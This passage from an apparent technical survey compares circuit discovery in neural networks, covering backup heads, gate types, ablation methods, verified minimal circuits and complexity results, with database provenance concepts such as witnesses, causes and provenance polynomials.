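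Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identify two such steps. Before the output, the network rescales its numbers according to their overall spread, so losing one contribution can enlarge the others. Small groups of neurons also appear to cancel part of a signal, and to cancel less of it when the signal weakens. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, on general text as well as narrow tasks. The repair is usually incomplete and varies a lot between prompts, and it sometimes overshoots the original effect.

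*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that removing a head causes the compensation. It traces the opposition between heads to a fixed coupling that already operates in the intact model, and classes the seven heads that fit its account of this task as counterweights. If that is right, an ablation only reveals how the heads depend on one another. The contrast with a database remains, because table rows have no such coupling.

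Not every behaviour has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for the concept of being alive from each of four models, then used the same method to search the remaining connections for a replacement. The best replacement circuits scored close to zero. The search could still have missed a backup that is spread over many connections or that works only on other kinds of text.

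### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

Ablating one head at a time in an intact model cannot reveal a fully dormant backup. When q is 1 in the formula q + (1 − q)·b, removing b changes nothing, and neither does removing a component with no connection to the output. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as long as the primary heads are in place.

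Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head twice. The researcher first chooses a set S of primary heads. For every other head u, the method then computes

growth of u = E(removing u when S is gone) − E(removing u from the intact model).

E is the size of the change in the output. It is the variance of the changes in all the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over sentences. A dormant backup has a small effect in the intact model and a large one without S. A head that has the same effect in both conditions has a growth of zero. In Meliou and colleagues' terms, S is a contingency chosen in advance.

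With the three name movers as S, the method ranked the other 141 heads. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when Gong and colleagues ranked heads by single ablation. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage at similar depth, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does.

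They then asked whether the top eight heads fill the gap in the circuit. They removed only the name movers, rather than trying every K, and compared the drop in the full model's score with the drop in the circuit's. The completeness gap is the difference between the two drops.

| Circuit | Completeness gap |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit, without the backups | 0.47 |
| Primary circuit and eight random heads | 0.50 |
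| Documented circuit | 0.30 |
| Primary circuit and the eight heads with the most growth | 0.24 |
| Primary circuit and the eight heads with the largest effect once S is gone | 0.18 |

The eight heads with the most growth reduce the gap more than the documented backups do, although only four of the eight are documented backups. This may mean the original list was incomplete, which would fit its arbitrary threshold. But the heads in the last row include only one documented backup and give the smallest gap of all, so a small gap is weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

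Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and add a check. They remove the name movers together with the selected heads, and compare the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The scores differed by 0.99 on average for the heads with the most growth, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the heads with the largest effect. They call 0.99 a close match, but it is a large difference relative to the intact model's score of 2.57. The methods differ more clearly when the models' full output probabilities are compared, with a divergence of 0.17 for the heads with the most growth and about 0.47 for the other two selections.

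The combined removals show how misleading single ablations can be. Removing the three name movers lowers the score by 0.28 and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30. The drops from removing each head alone add up to only 0.67. About half of the score remains with all eleven removed, so the model has other ways of finding the name.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit, because no other circuit has documented backup heads to check against. Gong and colleagues compared the growth scores with a direct measure of how much each head contributes to repair, in twelve tests on four kinds of heads. The correlation was positive in eleven of the tests but averaged only 0.12. The method also requires someone to supply S, and it cannot identify which heads are primary.

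### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute incomplete circuits to how search methods treat alternatives. They sort the connections that feed a component B into three kinds of gate, and build each kind in a toy network with two inputs, A1 and A2. Each input is 1 when present and 0 when removed, except in the ADDER gate, where A2 is 1.5 when present.

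| Gate | Value of B | Both present | Only A1 | Only A2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, A1 + A2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − A1 − A2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | A1 + A2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The AND gate is the same calculation as the neuron h1 in the flight network.

Most search methods use noising. They run the model on a normal sentence and replace the signal on one connection with its value from a corrupted sentence, such as one with a different name. If the output changes, the connection matters. Noising finds both inputs of an ADDER and both inputs of an AND gate, where losing either one switches B off. It fails for an OR gate, because B stays on when only one input is lost. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted sentence and restores one connection at a time. Restoring either input of an OR gate switches B on, but with an AND gate B stays off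 until both inputs are restored.

Noising searches differ in how much of an OR gate they find. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection with all the others in place, so it finds neither input. ACDC tests connections in turn and discards those that make no difference. It discards the first input of an OR gate, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. EdgePruning learns a small set of connections to keep and also ends up with one input. Which input remains depends on the search order in ACDC and on the starting values in EdgePruning. As with "P or Q", a method that returns a single minimal explanation has to pick one of the alternatives. Two runs can therefore produce different circuits, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful if their contributions match.

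Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising search and a denoising search. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the other lacks, and these will get the wrong label.

Gates that feed into other gates also cause problems for one-at-a-time tests. In the flight network, removing x1 when all the flights run leaves the answer at "yes", and restoring x1 alone when none run leaves it at "no". The same is true of x2, x3 and x4, so the tests miss every flight that matters, even when run in both directions. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each gate feeds directly into the output, which is rarely true in a deep network.

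On the indirect-object task, OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates join heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needs input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. ADDER gates contribute most to the output, and the three name movers feed the output through an ADDER gate.

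The proportions of the gates vary with the search method, even for the same model and tasks. ACDC returns nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and EdgePruning return far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning also returns few AND connections, so most of its circuit consists of ADDERs. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to ACDC keeping everything above a threshold, while the other methods tend to select connections with a large individual effect. This variation makes it hard to say how common each gate is in GPT-2 small itself.

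AND corresponds to a product in a provenance polynomial, and OR corresponds to a sum if we ask only whether any derivation remains. Chen and colleagues do not mention these polynomials.

An ADDER has no Boolean counterpart, because its output is an amount. To turn that amount into a yes-or-no answer, we have to choose a threshold, which determines how the answer depends on the inputs. In the example with inputs of 1 and 1.5, a threshold of 0.5 makes the gate an OR, since either input is enough. A threshold of 2 makes it an AND. With a threshold of 1.2, the answer depends on A2 alone. The output of the flight network, h1 + h2, is an ADDER if we read it as a number and an OR if we read it as a yes-or-no answer.

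Evaluating the polynomial with numbers comes closer, since f1·f2 + f3·f4 equals 2 when both routes are open. But that number counts derivations, so adding one can never lower it. The negative name movers lower the total, and nothing in a provenance polynomial corresponds to them.

### A cheaper test of completeness

To avoid searching all subsets, Chen and colleagues use another definition of completeness from earlier work. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the model can still do the task. They argue that this is also more reliable than testing a small sample of the possible sets K.

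The removal test requires something different from faithfulness. To pass it, a circuit must contain both inputs to an OR gate, because a remaining input would keep the gate on, but it needs only one input to an AND gate. In database terms, a faithful circuit contains a witness, while a circuit that passes the removal test contains a cause.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied the removal test to 75 circuits in five Pythia models. Accuracy fell to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. Such results rule out an intact backup outside the circuit, but they do not show that the circuit includes everything the model uses. In GPT-2 small, knocking out the first block of neurons makes the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. That block alone would therefore pass the removal test, though it explains almost nothing about how the model chooses between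 Mary and John.

### What counts as removing a head

All of these criteria depend on what replaces a missing component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders remeasured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the method (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024). Faithfulness fell when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ignored the token positions at which each head is supposed to act. It rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. When they used both connections and specific positions, which is closest to how Wang and colleagues describe the circuit, median faithfulness was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does.

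Wang and colleagues average the scores before taking a percentage. Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Some sentences reach tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model rates the two names almost equally likely and the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The circuit can therefore match the full model well on average but poorly on many sentences.

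Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, and they do not conclude that one method is right. They demonstrate this on a tiny network built by hand to report what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removes the position and makes the answer wrong, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection is necessary only under the first test. When they judged three automatic search methods by the kind of ablation the methods themselves use, all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

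For the indirect-object task, they suggest zero ablation if the explanation should include how the model comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it only needs to cover the choice between names. Classifiers raise the same issue, since a minimal set of inputs means little until someone states which values the other inputs may take. The question doesn't arise in a database because a missing row has only one meaning.

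Some findings depend less on this choice. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with zeros, averages, activations from other sentences and random noise. A documented backup head still ranked above another head chosen at random 94% to 97% of the time.

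## Circuits with proved minimality in image classifiers

The tests of the indirect-object circuit replace each missing head with a single value, and the results change when researchers choose a different value. A verifier avoids this problem for sets of inputs by checking a whole range of alternatives at once. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan apply the same approach to circuits, searching small image classifiers for circuits that provably match the full network across such a range. They also distinguish four grades of minimality.

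### Two kinds of robustness

Let M(z) be the full network's output on an input z. Let C(z | α) be the output of a circuit C on z when every part outside C is held at the activations α.

A circuit is input-robust if α is fixed, for example at zero, and the circuit stays close to the network as the input varies:

|C(z | α) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z.

The region consists of small boxes around a few sample images, and δ is a chosen tolerance.

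A circuit is patching-robust if the input x is fixed and the circuit stays close to the network as the patched activations vary:

|C(x | α) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every α that some input in Z produces outside C.

This is sufficiency in the strong sense, up to a tolerance.

The two tests can give different results on the flight network. When all flights run, the network's output h1 + h2 is 2. A circuit that keeps h1 and sets h2 to zero outputs 1, which is off by 1. But if the inputs in Z lie between 0.9 and 1, then patching gives h2 a value between 0.8 and 1, and the circuit is off by at most 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.4, even the empty circuit is patching-robust, because patching both neurons changes the output by at most 0.4.

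### Checking a circuit and a network side by side

A verifier takes one network and one input region, but these definitions require comparing two computations. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a single larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input-robustness, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. In the copy, the parts outside the circuit stay at α. The combined network outputs both results, and the verifier checks that they differ by at most δ for every input in Z.

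For patching-robustness, the circuit gets the fixed image x and the full network gets an image z that varies within the region. Extra connections copy the activations of the non-circuit parts from the full network into the circuit. Checking both properties together takes three branches: one for the circuit, one for the reference output and one to supply the patches.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes ranges for the outputs. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it came first among 13 tools. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, so a case very close to the boundary can come out differently from the proof when the network runs.

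### Four grades of minimality

To separate the grades, Hadad and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, and v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

⊕ is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining a value with itself gives 0, so equal parts cancel. The network combines all six parts with ⊕. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do the two copies of x1 ⊕ x2, which leaves x2. A circuit works if it also outputs x2 for every input.

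| Grade | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any selection of parts breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer parts | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} computes x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2. Without v1 it outputs 0, and without either v2 or v3 it outputs x2 ⊕ x1, so no single part can be removed. But v2 and v3 can be removed together, because v1 alone computes x2. The circuit {v2, v4} computes x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and neither part does so alone, so nothing can be removed from it, yet it is still twice the size of {v1}.

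The paper gives {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, with v1 as the one essential part. This is a mistake, because removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal. The full network is a correct example, because removing v6 alone leaves the output unchanged.

### When greedy removal works

Greedy removal is the deletion search from the work on inputs, applied to components. On the XOR network, it removes only v6, whatever order it tries the components in. This leaves five components when one would be enough, and further passes would not remove any more.

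The test is not monotone, because the circuit {v1} passes but {v1, v2} fails. If it were monotone, trying to remove each part once would be enough for subset-minimality because, as with inputs, a part that could not be removed early in the search could not be removed later either.

Ordinary neurons can cause the same failure. In another example from the paper, v1 and v2 both compute max(0, x), v3 passes on x, and the output is v1 − v2 + v3. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output equals x. If removed parts are set to zero, removing any one of the three changes the output, but removing v1 and v2 together does not. Greedy removal therefore keeps the whole network.

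Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotone under three conditions:

- The circuit must match the network for every input z in Z and, at the same time, for every patch α that comes from an input in a second region Z′.
- Z′ must contain Z.
- The activations that Z′ produces must be closed under concatenation. If some parts take their activations from one input and other parts from another, a single input in Z′ must be able to produce the same mixture.

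The proof compares the values a part can take before and after it is added to a circuit. A part outside the circuit can take any value that it has somewhere in Z′. Adding it limits it to the value that the circuit computes, which is already one of those values. The larger circuit can therefore produce only outputs that the smaller one could also produce, so its largest error cannot be greater. Learning another true fact about a database narrows the possible completions in the same way.

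The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. In the three-neuron example, v1 and v2 are always equal, so no input gives v1 = 1 and v2 = 0. When both regions are the interval from 0 to 1, the circuit {v3} passes because the patched values of v1 and v2 come from the same input and cancel. Adding v1 to the circuit makes it fail, because v1 then follows the circuit's input while v2 still follows the patch. The test is therefore not monotone, even though the first two conditions hold.

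Networks with several layers have a more general problem. For any two inputs in Z′, the condition requires a single input that produces the first layer's activations from one and the second layer's activations from the other. But if each layer reads only the one before it, the first layer determines the second, so the two original inputs must agree on the second layer. The second layer therefore cannot vary at all across Z′. Hardly any trained network will satisfy this, so the theorem does not establish subset-minimality for ordinary deep networks.

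One possible repair is to let each neuron outside the circuit vary independently over a range computed layer by layer. The test would be monotone, but it would include combinations of activations that never occur, as Refaeli and colleagues' stricter definition for inputs does. The circuits would probably be larger.

### Circuits and blocking sets

A blocking set is a set of parts that includes at least one part from every working circuit. When the test is monotone, we can check whether a set is blocking with a single test of whether the full network fails when those parts are patched.

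Blocking sets correspond to causes in the hitting-set lemma for queries. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for a monotone test, a smallest set that shares a part with every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. Finding such a set is NP-complete in general, but existing solvers often find one quickly.

The algorithm tests single parts, then pairs, then triples, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set. After each round, it computes the smallest set that meets every blocking set found so far and uses the verifier to check whether this set works as a circuit. Every working circuit has to meet all the same blocking sets, so the size of this set is a lower bound. If the set works, no smaller circuit exists.

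In the flights example, the search finds nothing among single flights, then finds the four causes among pairs. The smallest sets that share a flight with each cause are the two routes, {f1, f2} and {f3, f4}. Either one passes the check, so the search can stop without looking at triples.

The computation required rises steeply with the size of the sets. A network with 34 parts has 6,579 sets of up to three parts, each of which may need a verifier query. However, the queries are independent, so they can run on many computers at once.

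### Results on four image datasets

Hadad and colleagues ran greedy removal twice on each batch of three images, setting removed parts to zero both times. In one run, a circuit only had to match the network on the three images themselves. In the other, the verifier had to prove the match across the whole region around them. The parts were neurons for MNIST and filters for the other datasets. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. TaxiNet is a set of synthetic runway images from which a network estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft.

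| Dataset | Parts in network | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average time, sampled | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

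All the verified circuits necessarily held across the region, because the search removed a part only after a proof that the circuit would hold without it. The more informative result is that the guarantee added only between one and three parts on average.

The low figures for the sampled circuits need careful reading because greedy removal continues until almost no tolerance is left. A slight change to the image can then push the difference over the limit without changing the circuit's answer. When the test on MNIST instead required the correct class to keep half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. The sampled circuits were also much smaller, with 5.2 neurons on average against 12.0 for the verified ones.

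The standard test is also loose. It compares only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for traffic signs. If the other logits stay the same, a shift of 2 changes the odds of the correct class by a factor of about 7, and a shift of 5 by a factor of about 150. The other logits can also change, so a circuit can pass the test and still predict a different class.

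The size of the region matters as much for circuits as it did for inputs. With a radius of 0.005 around each MNIST image, the verified circuits had an average of 14.5 of the network's 34 neurons. A radius of 0.05 extends the guarantee to a wider range of images, but the verified circuits then averaged 28.8 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits held.

For patching-robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits found by setting the parts outside the circuit to zero or to their average. Between 33% and 63% of the unverified circuits held across the range of patches. These figures exclude circuits for which the verifier ran out of time, which happened in 31% of cases for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the verified circuits were smaller than those from zero patching (17.0 neurons against 20.0), probably because activations from a similar image disturb the network less than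 zeros do, as with h2 in the flight network. On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 0.1, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, so those circuits are hardly simpler than the full network.

The search for smallest circuits used only MNIST, with 50 single images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs greedy removal reached the lower bound exactly, and in others the verifier confirmed that the set computed from the blocking sets was a working circuit. Either outcome would prove that the circuit is the smallest if the test is monotone. A test that is not monotone could have produced a circuit smaller than its lower bound, but none appeared, so the test may be close to monotone in practice. The researchers excluded one run that returned the empty circuit because nothing within the range could move the output far enough.

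### How hard the search is in general

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that long running times come partly from the circuit discovery problem itself, not only from weaknesses in current verifiers. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat single neurons as the parts of a circuit. A local circuit must reproduce the network's output on one given input, while a global circuit must do so on every possible input.

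| Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a working circuit with at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that meet every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Finding a small sufficient set of inputs is also a Σ₂ᵖ problem. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between local and global circuits partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test set and then fail elsewhere. They also prove that the smallest circuit is hard to approximate, and that the difficulty does not come from depth alone. Under standard assumptions, even for shallow networks, no algorithm can make the explosive growth in running time depend only on the number of layers. Whether an algorithm can quickly find a subset-minimal local circuit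 of any size is an open question.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find. Removing neurons one at a time, in any order, eventually breaks a working network, so at some point removing a single neuron turns a working circuit into a failing one. For 34 neurons, binary search finds such a point in at most six tests. The rest of the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues expect much the same from ACDC, the method that discards connections one at a time. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They add that their results apply to neuron-level searches in language models, because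 these models are transformers, which contain multilayer perceptrons.

### What carries over to language models

The definitions and the side-by-side construction make sense for any network, and α,β-CROWN accepts transformers. But Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and the networks in the circuit experiments are tiny. The MNIST classifier, for example, has 10,479 parameters. The main difficulty with a model like GPT-2 small is computing tight ranges through so many layers of arithmetic. The number of parts is a smaller obstacle, since GPT-2 small has only twice as many heads as the CIFAR-10 network has filters.

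Text also lacks a natural counterpart to a small box around an image. A small region around one token's embedding will usually contain no other token, so a proof for that region would cover no other sentence.

Some guarantees for language models cover how stable the choice of connections is, rather than whether the circuit is minimal. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs an existing search on 1,000 random selections of the example sentences and keeps only the connections that the search chooses consistently. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to include a connection then stays the same if someone adds, removes or swaps up to a stated number of examples. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuit has 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary search, and both have 100% accuracy. The certificate does not guarantee that the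 circuit matches the model, because a search could make the same wrong choice every time. The paper tests that match only on samples.

Other papers do not aim for minimal circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, reports whole populations of heads. Its sufficiency test keeps 67 heads at one position and replaces the others there. When the replacements are averages over natural text, the correct answer's lead falls from +1.13 to about −0.8, so the 67 heads preserve none of the behaviour with this kind of replacement.

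Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, come closest to looking for a sufficient set inside a language model. Their method, also called WASD, searches for a few neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, that keep the next token the same when the prompt changes. A condition fixes one neuron at one activation, and a rule r is a set of such conditions. The precision of a rule for a prompt x is

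the probability that the model with r imposed gives the same token for an edited prompt as the unaltered model gives for x.

The edits delete or replace tokens. A rule counts as sufficient if its precision is at least 0.9. The search ranks neurons by their estimated contribution to the output and adds each one that raises the precision, until the precision reaches the threshold. It then tries once to drop each neuron.

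The rules had an average precision of 91.9% with 1.5 neurons for sentences from film reviews, and 92.6% with 2.8 neurons for factual statements. Fixing the three, five or ten neurons with the largest contributions gave a precision between 31% and 50%.

The guarantee is a frequency measured on sampled edits, not a proof. Even if the estimate is exact, up to one edited prompt in ten may produce a different token. The rules are not provably minimal either. Adding a neuron can lower the precision, so a single pass of removals can leave neurons that could still be removed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may stop at a local optimum.

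WASD also differs from a witness in the values it uses. It sets each neuron in the rule to 6.5 times the highest activation that neuron reached on the edited prompts, instead of holding it at its activation on the original prompt. The rule therefore shows that forcing these neurons to an extreme value is enough to produce the token, but not that their actual values were enough. A database witness contains only rows that are already in the table, whereas forcing the activations is closer to inserting a new row that produces the desired answer.

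Such a rule can still be useful for control. Yu and colleagues used a handful of Chinese prompts to find neurons that favour Chinese output, then fixed those neurons' values while the model completed English sentences. The model continued in Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% with prompting alone. The neurons would not have had those values without the intervention, so the rule does not explain any completion the model would have written by itself.

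## One function computed in several ways

A circuit belongs to a particular network. Another network could give the same output for every input without containing a circuit like it. Should the two networks get the same explanation? Database researchers have to answer a similar question, because database systems routinely replace a query with an equivalent one that runs faster.

### A redundant join

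Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database. In *Reexamining Some Holy Grails of Data Provenance*, Glavic and Miller call a kind of provenance *insensitive to query rewriting* if equivalent queries always have the same provenance.

The example is a table with two columns, A and B, and four rows: r1 = (1, 2), r2 = (1, 3), r3 = (2, 3) and r4 = (2, 5). The query Qa returns the table. The query Qb pairs each row with every row that has the same value in column A, then keeps only the first row of each pair. Every row pairs with itself, so Qb also returns the whole table, whatever it contains.

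The result (1, 2) has the polynomial r1 under Qa. Under Qb, r1 pairs with itself and with r2, so the polynomial is r1² + r1·r2. This includes r2 in the result's provenance, even though the result would still be there without r2.

| Provenance of (1, 2) | Qa | Qb |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal witnesses | {r1} | {r1} |
| Causes | r1 | r1 |
| Why-provenance | {r1} | {r1} and {r1, r2} |
| Where-provenance of the value 1 | Column A of r1 | Column A of r1 and of r2 |
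| Polynomial | r1 | r1² + r1·r2 |

Minimal witnesses and causes are the same for equivalent queries because their definitions depend only on what a query returns on different sets of rows. The other definitions depend on the query's steps, so a redundant step can add to the provenance they produce.

The comparison also depends on what counts as the same answer. If the database keeps duplicate rows, Qb returns (1, 2) twice and Qa returns it once, so they are no longer equivalent. Setting every variable in the polynomials to 1 gives these counts. Glavic and Miller note that under this stricter standard, rewriting a query as an equivalent one does not change its polynomials. The same issue arises for neural networks, because two classifiers can predict the same class for every input but assign different probabilities.

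### Should provenance ignore rewriting?

The main arguments for insensitivity concern the optimiser, the part of a database system that chooses the fastest version of a query. If provenance follows the query as the user wrote it, it may describe steps the system never ran. If the system has to preserve the provenance as well as the result, it can't use every faster version. Researchers also tend to favour insensitivity because query equivalence is well studied and useful elsewhere.

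Glavic and Miller dismiss the last argument as an appeal to tradition. They accept that the provenance may not match the steps the system ran, but think it is reasonable to explain the query the user wrote. Insensitive provenance can itself be harder to compute, so the gain in speed is uncertain. They conclude that insensitivity suits some kinds of provenance but not those that describe how data moves through a query or how the query combines it.

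One way to make where-provenance insensitive to how a query is written is to collect the source cells from all equivalent queries. But one can always add a redundant join like the one in Qb, so the sources then include every cell in the same column with the same value. Even for Qa, which only lists the table, r2 becomes a source of the value 1 in (1, 2).

Adding unions to the query language can change the provenance of Qa, even though Qa doesn't use a union. The provenance can then include cells from another table that Qa never reads.

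### The part common to all equivalent queries

Amsterdamer, Deutch and colleagues (2011), in *On Provenance Minimization*, take the opposite approach and keep only the provenance that appears in the computation of every equivalent query. They call this the core. For the result (1, 2), the core is r1.

The flight query gives a slightly larger example. Suppose someone adds the condition that at least one flight leaves Paris. This changes no answer, because any route from Paris already starts with such a flight. But each route now pairs with each of the three flights from Paris, and the polynomial of (Paris, Athens) becomes

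f1²·f2 + f1·f2·f3 + f1·f2·f5 + f1·f3·f4 + f3²·f4 + f3·f4·f5.

The direct flight f5 appears in two of these products, although it does not help a traveller who wants to change planes. The core is still f1·f2 + f3·f4. Any equivalent query without negation must return (Paris, Athens) when the table contains only f1 and f2, but not when it contains only one of them. Its polynomial must therefore include a product that uses exactly these two flights. The same argument applies to f3 and f4.

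In both examples, the core contains the same information as the minimal witnesses. The core also removes the earlier conflict between proofs and causes for "P or (P and Q)". That formula is equivalent to P, so the proof that uses Q disappears.

Amsterdamer and colleagues give algorithms that turn a query into an equivalent one whose polynomial is always the core. *On provenance minimization* (2012), the journal version, calls such a query p-minimal. One can also compute the core of a single result from the polynomial of any equivalent query, without running a query again. The algorithms cover queries built from joins, unions and "not equal" conditions.

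Sometimes the part outside the core is needed. *Query By Provenance* (2016) describes a system that infers a query from example results and their provenance. If the system simplifies the inferred query by removing redundant parts, the query may no longer produce all the provenance given in the examples.

It is hard to see what the core of a neural network's computation would be, because the core would have to appear in every network that computes the same function, including networks with entirely different hidden neurons. Such a core could probably contain only facts about inputs and outputs.

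### What would change if the input changed

Cheney, Ahmed and Acar's *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* defines provenance by how changing the input affects the output. A part of the output depends on a part of the input if changing that part of the input may change that part of the output.

In one example, a protein table lists one molecular weight as −700, and a query that averages the weights of the proteins in each reaction returns a negative average. This average depends on the two weights averaged and on the identifiers used to match proteins with reactions. It does not depend on the proteins' names, so someone looking for the error can ignore them. Where-provenance would not help, because the database calculated the average instead of copying it.

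To make this precise, Cheney and colleagues give each part of the input a label and let the parts of the output carry labels too. The labels are correct if changing the input only at label c can affect only the parts of the output that carry c. Everything else in the output must stay the same, including its labels. Consider this function:

f(x, y) = y if x = 0, and x + 1 otherwise.

The result f(3, 7) = 4 needs only the label x, because no change to y can affect it. The result f(0, 7) = 7 needs both labels. Putting both labels on every result would also be correct but less informative, so the aim is to use as few labels as possible.

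No program can find the minimal labels for every query. Cheney and colleagues prove this by combining any two queries with a new true-or-false input y. The combined query returns yes if the two queries give the same result or y is true. If the two queries are equivalent, the answer is always yes and needs no label. If they differ on some database, the answer there depends on y, so it needs a label. A program that found minimal labels could therefore decide whether any two queries are equivalent, which is impossible for a query language this expressive. For formulas made only of "and", "or" and "not", the problem is solvable but intractable.

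Cheney and colleagues therefore compute approximations that may include too many labels but never too few. A dynamic approximation runs the query on labelled data. A sum gets the labels of all the numbers added, and an if-then-else gets the labels of its condition and of the branch that ran. For f, these rules give exactly the minimal labels.

A static approximation uses only the query and the columns of the tables, so it takes very little time. Without reading the data, it can't determine which branch will run, so it includes the labels of both and always treats f as depending on x and y. A user could first use the static approximation to narrow an error down to a few columns, then run dynamic tracking on those columns alone.

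Unlike the definition, these approximations can give different results for equivalent queries. Subtracting a table from itself always gives an empty table, but the dynamic rules label the result with everything in the original table. Neural network verifiers can have the same weakness. For example, their range arithmetic may not establish that a neuron minus itself is always 0. The same verifier can therefore give explanations of different sizes for two equivalent networks.

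Cheney and colleagues conjecture that every function has only one minimal labelling. The formula "P or Q" is a counterexample. One program can check P and look at Q only if P is false, while another checks Q first. When both are true, the dynamic rules label the first program's answer with P alone and the second's with Q alone. Neither label can be removed, because an answer with no labels would have to stay true and unlabelled after P became false, and again after Q became false. But "P or Q" is false once both are false.

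The same reasoning shows that the labelled inputs form a sufficient set, because the other inputs can change in any combination without affecting the answer. So a definition based only on behaviour can still allow several explanations, just as an answer can have several minimal witnesses.

### Equivalent networks

It is easy to build two different networks that compute exactly the same function. For example, one can double all the weights going into a max(0, ·) neuron, along with its constant term, and halve all the weights coming out. The neuron's activation doubles, but the network's output stays the same.

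In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider methods that explain a network's output by giving each input feature a number for its contribution relative to a baseline input. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires such a method to give identical numbers for any two networks that have the same output on every input. They argue that attribution assigns credit or blame for the output to the input features, which does not involve the implementation. Training can also reach different weights for the same function, depending on where it starts, and this should not change the explanation.

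This requirement is the same as insensitivity to query rewriting, although neither paper compares the two. It also corresponds to the "model-agnostic" queries in recent database work on querying neural networks.

Several well-known methods violate the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

f(x1, x2) = max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))

g(x1, x2) = max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

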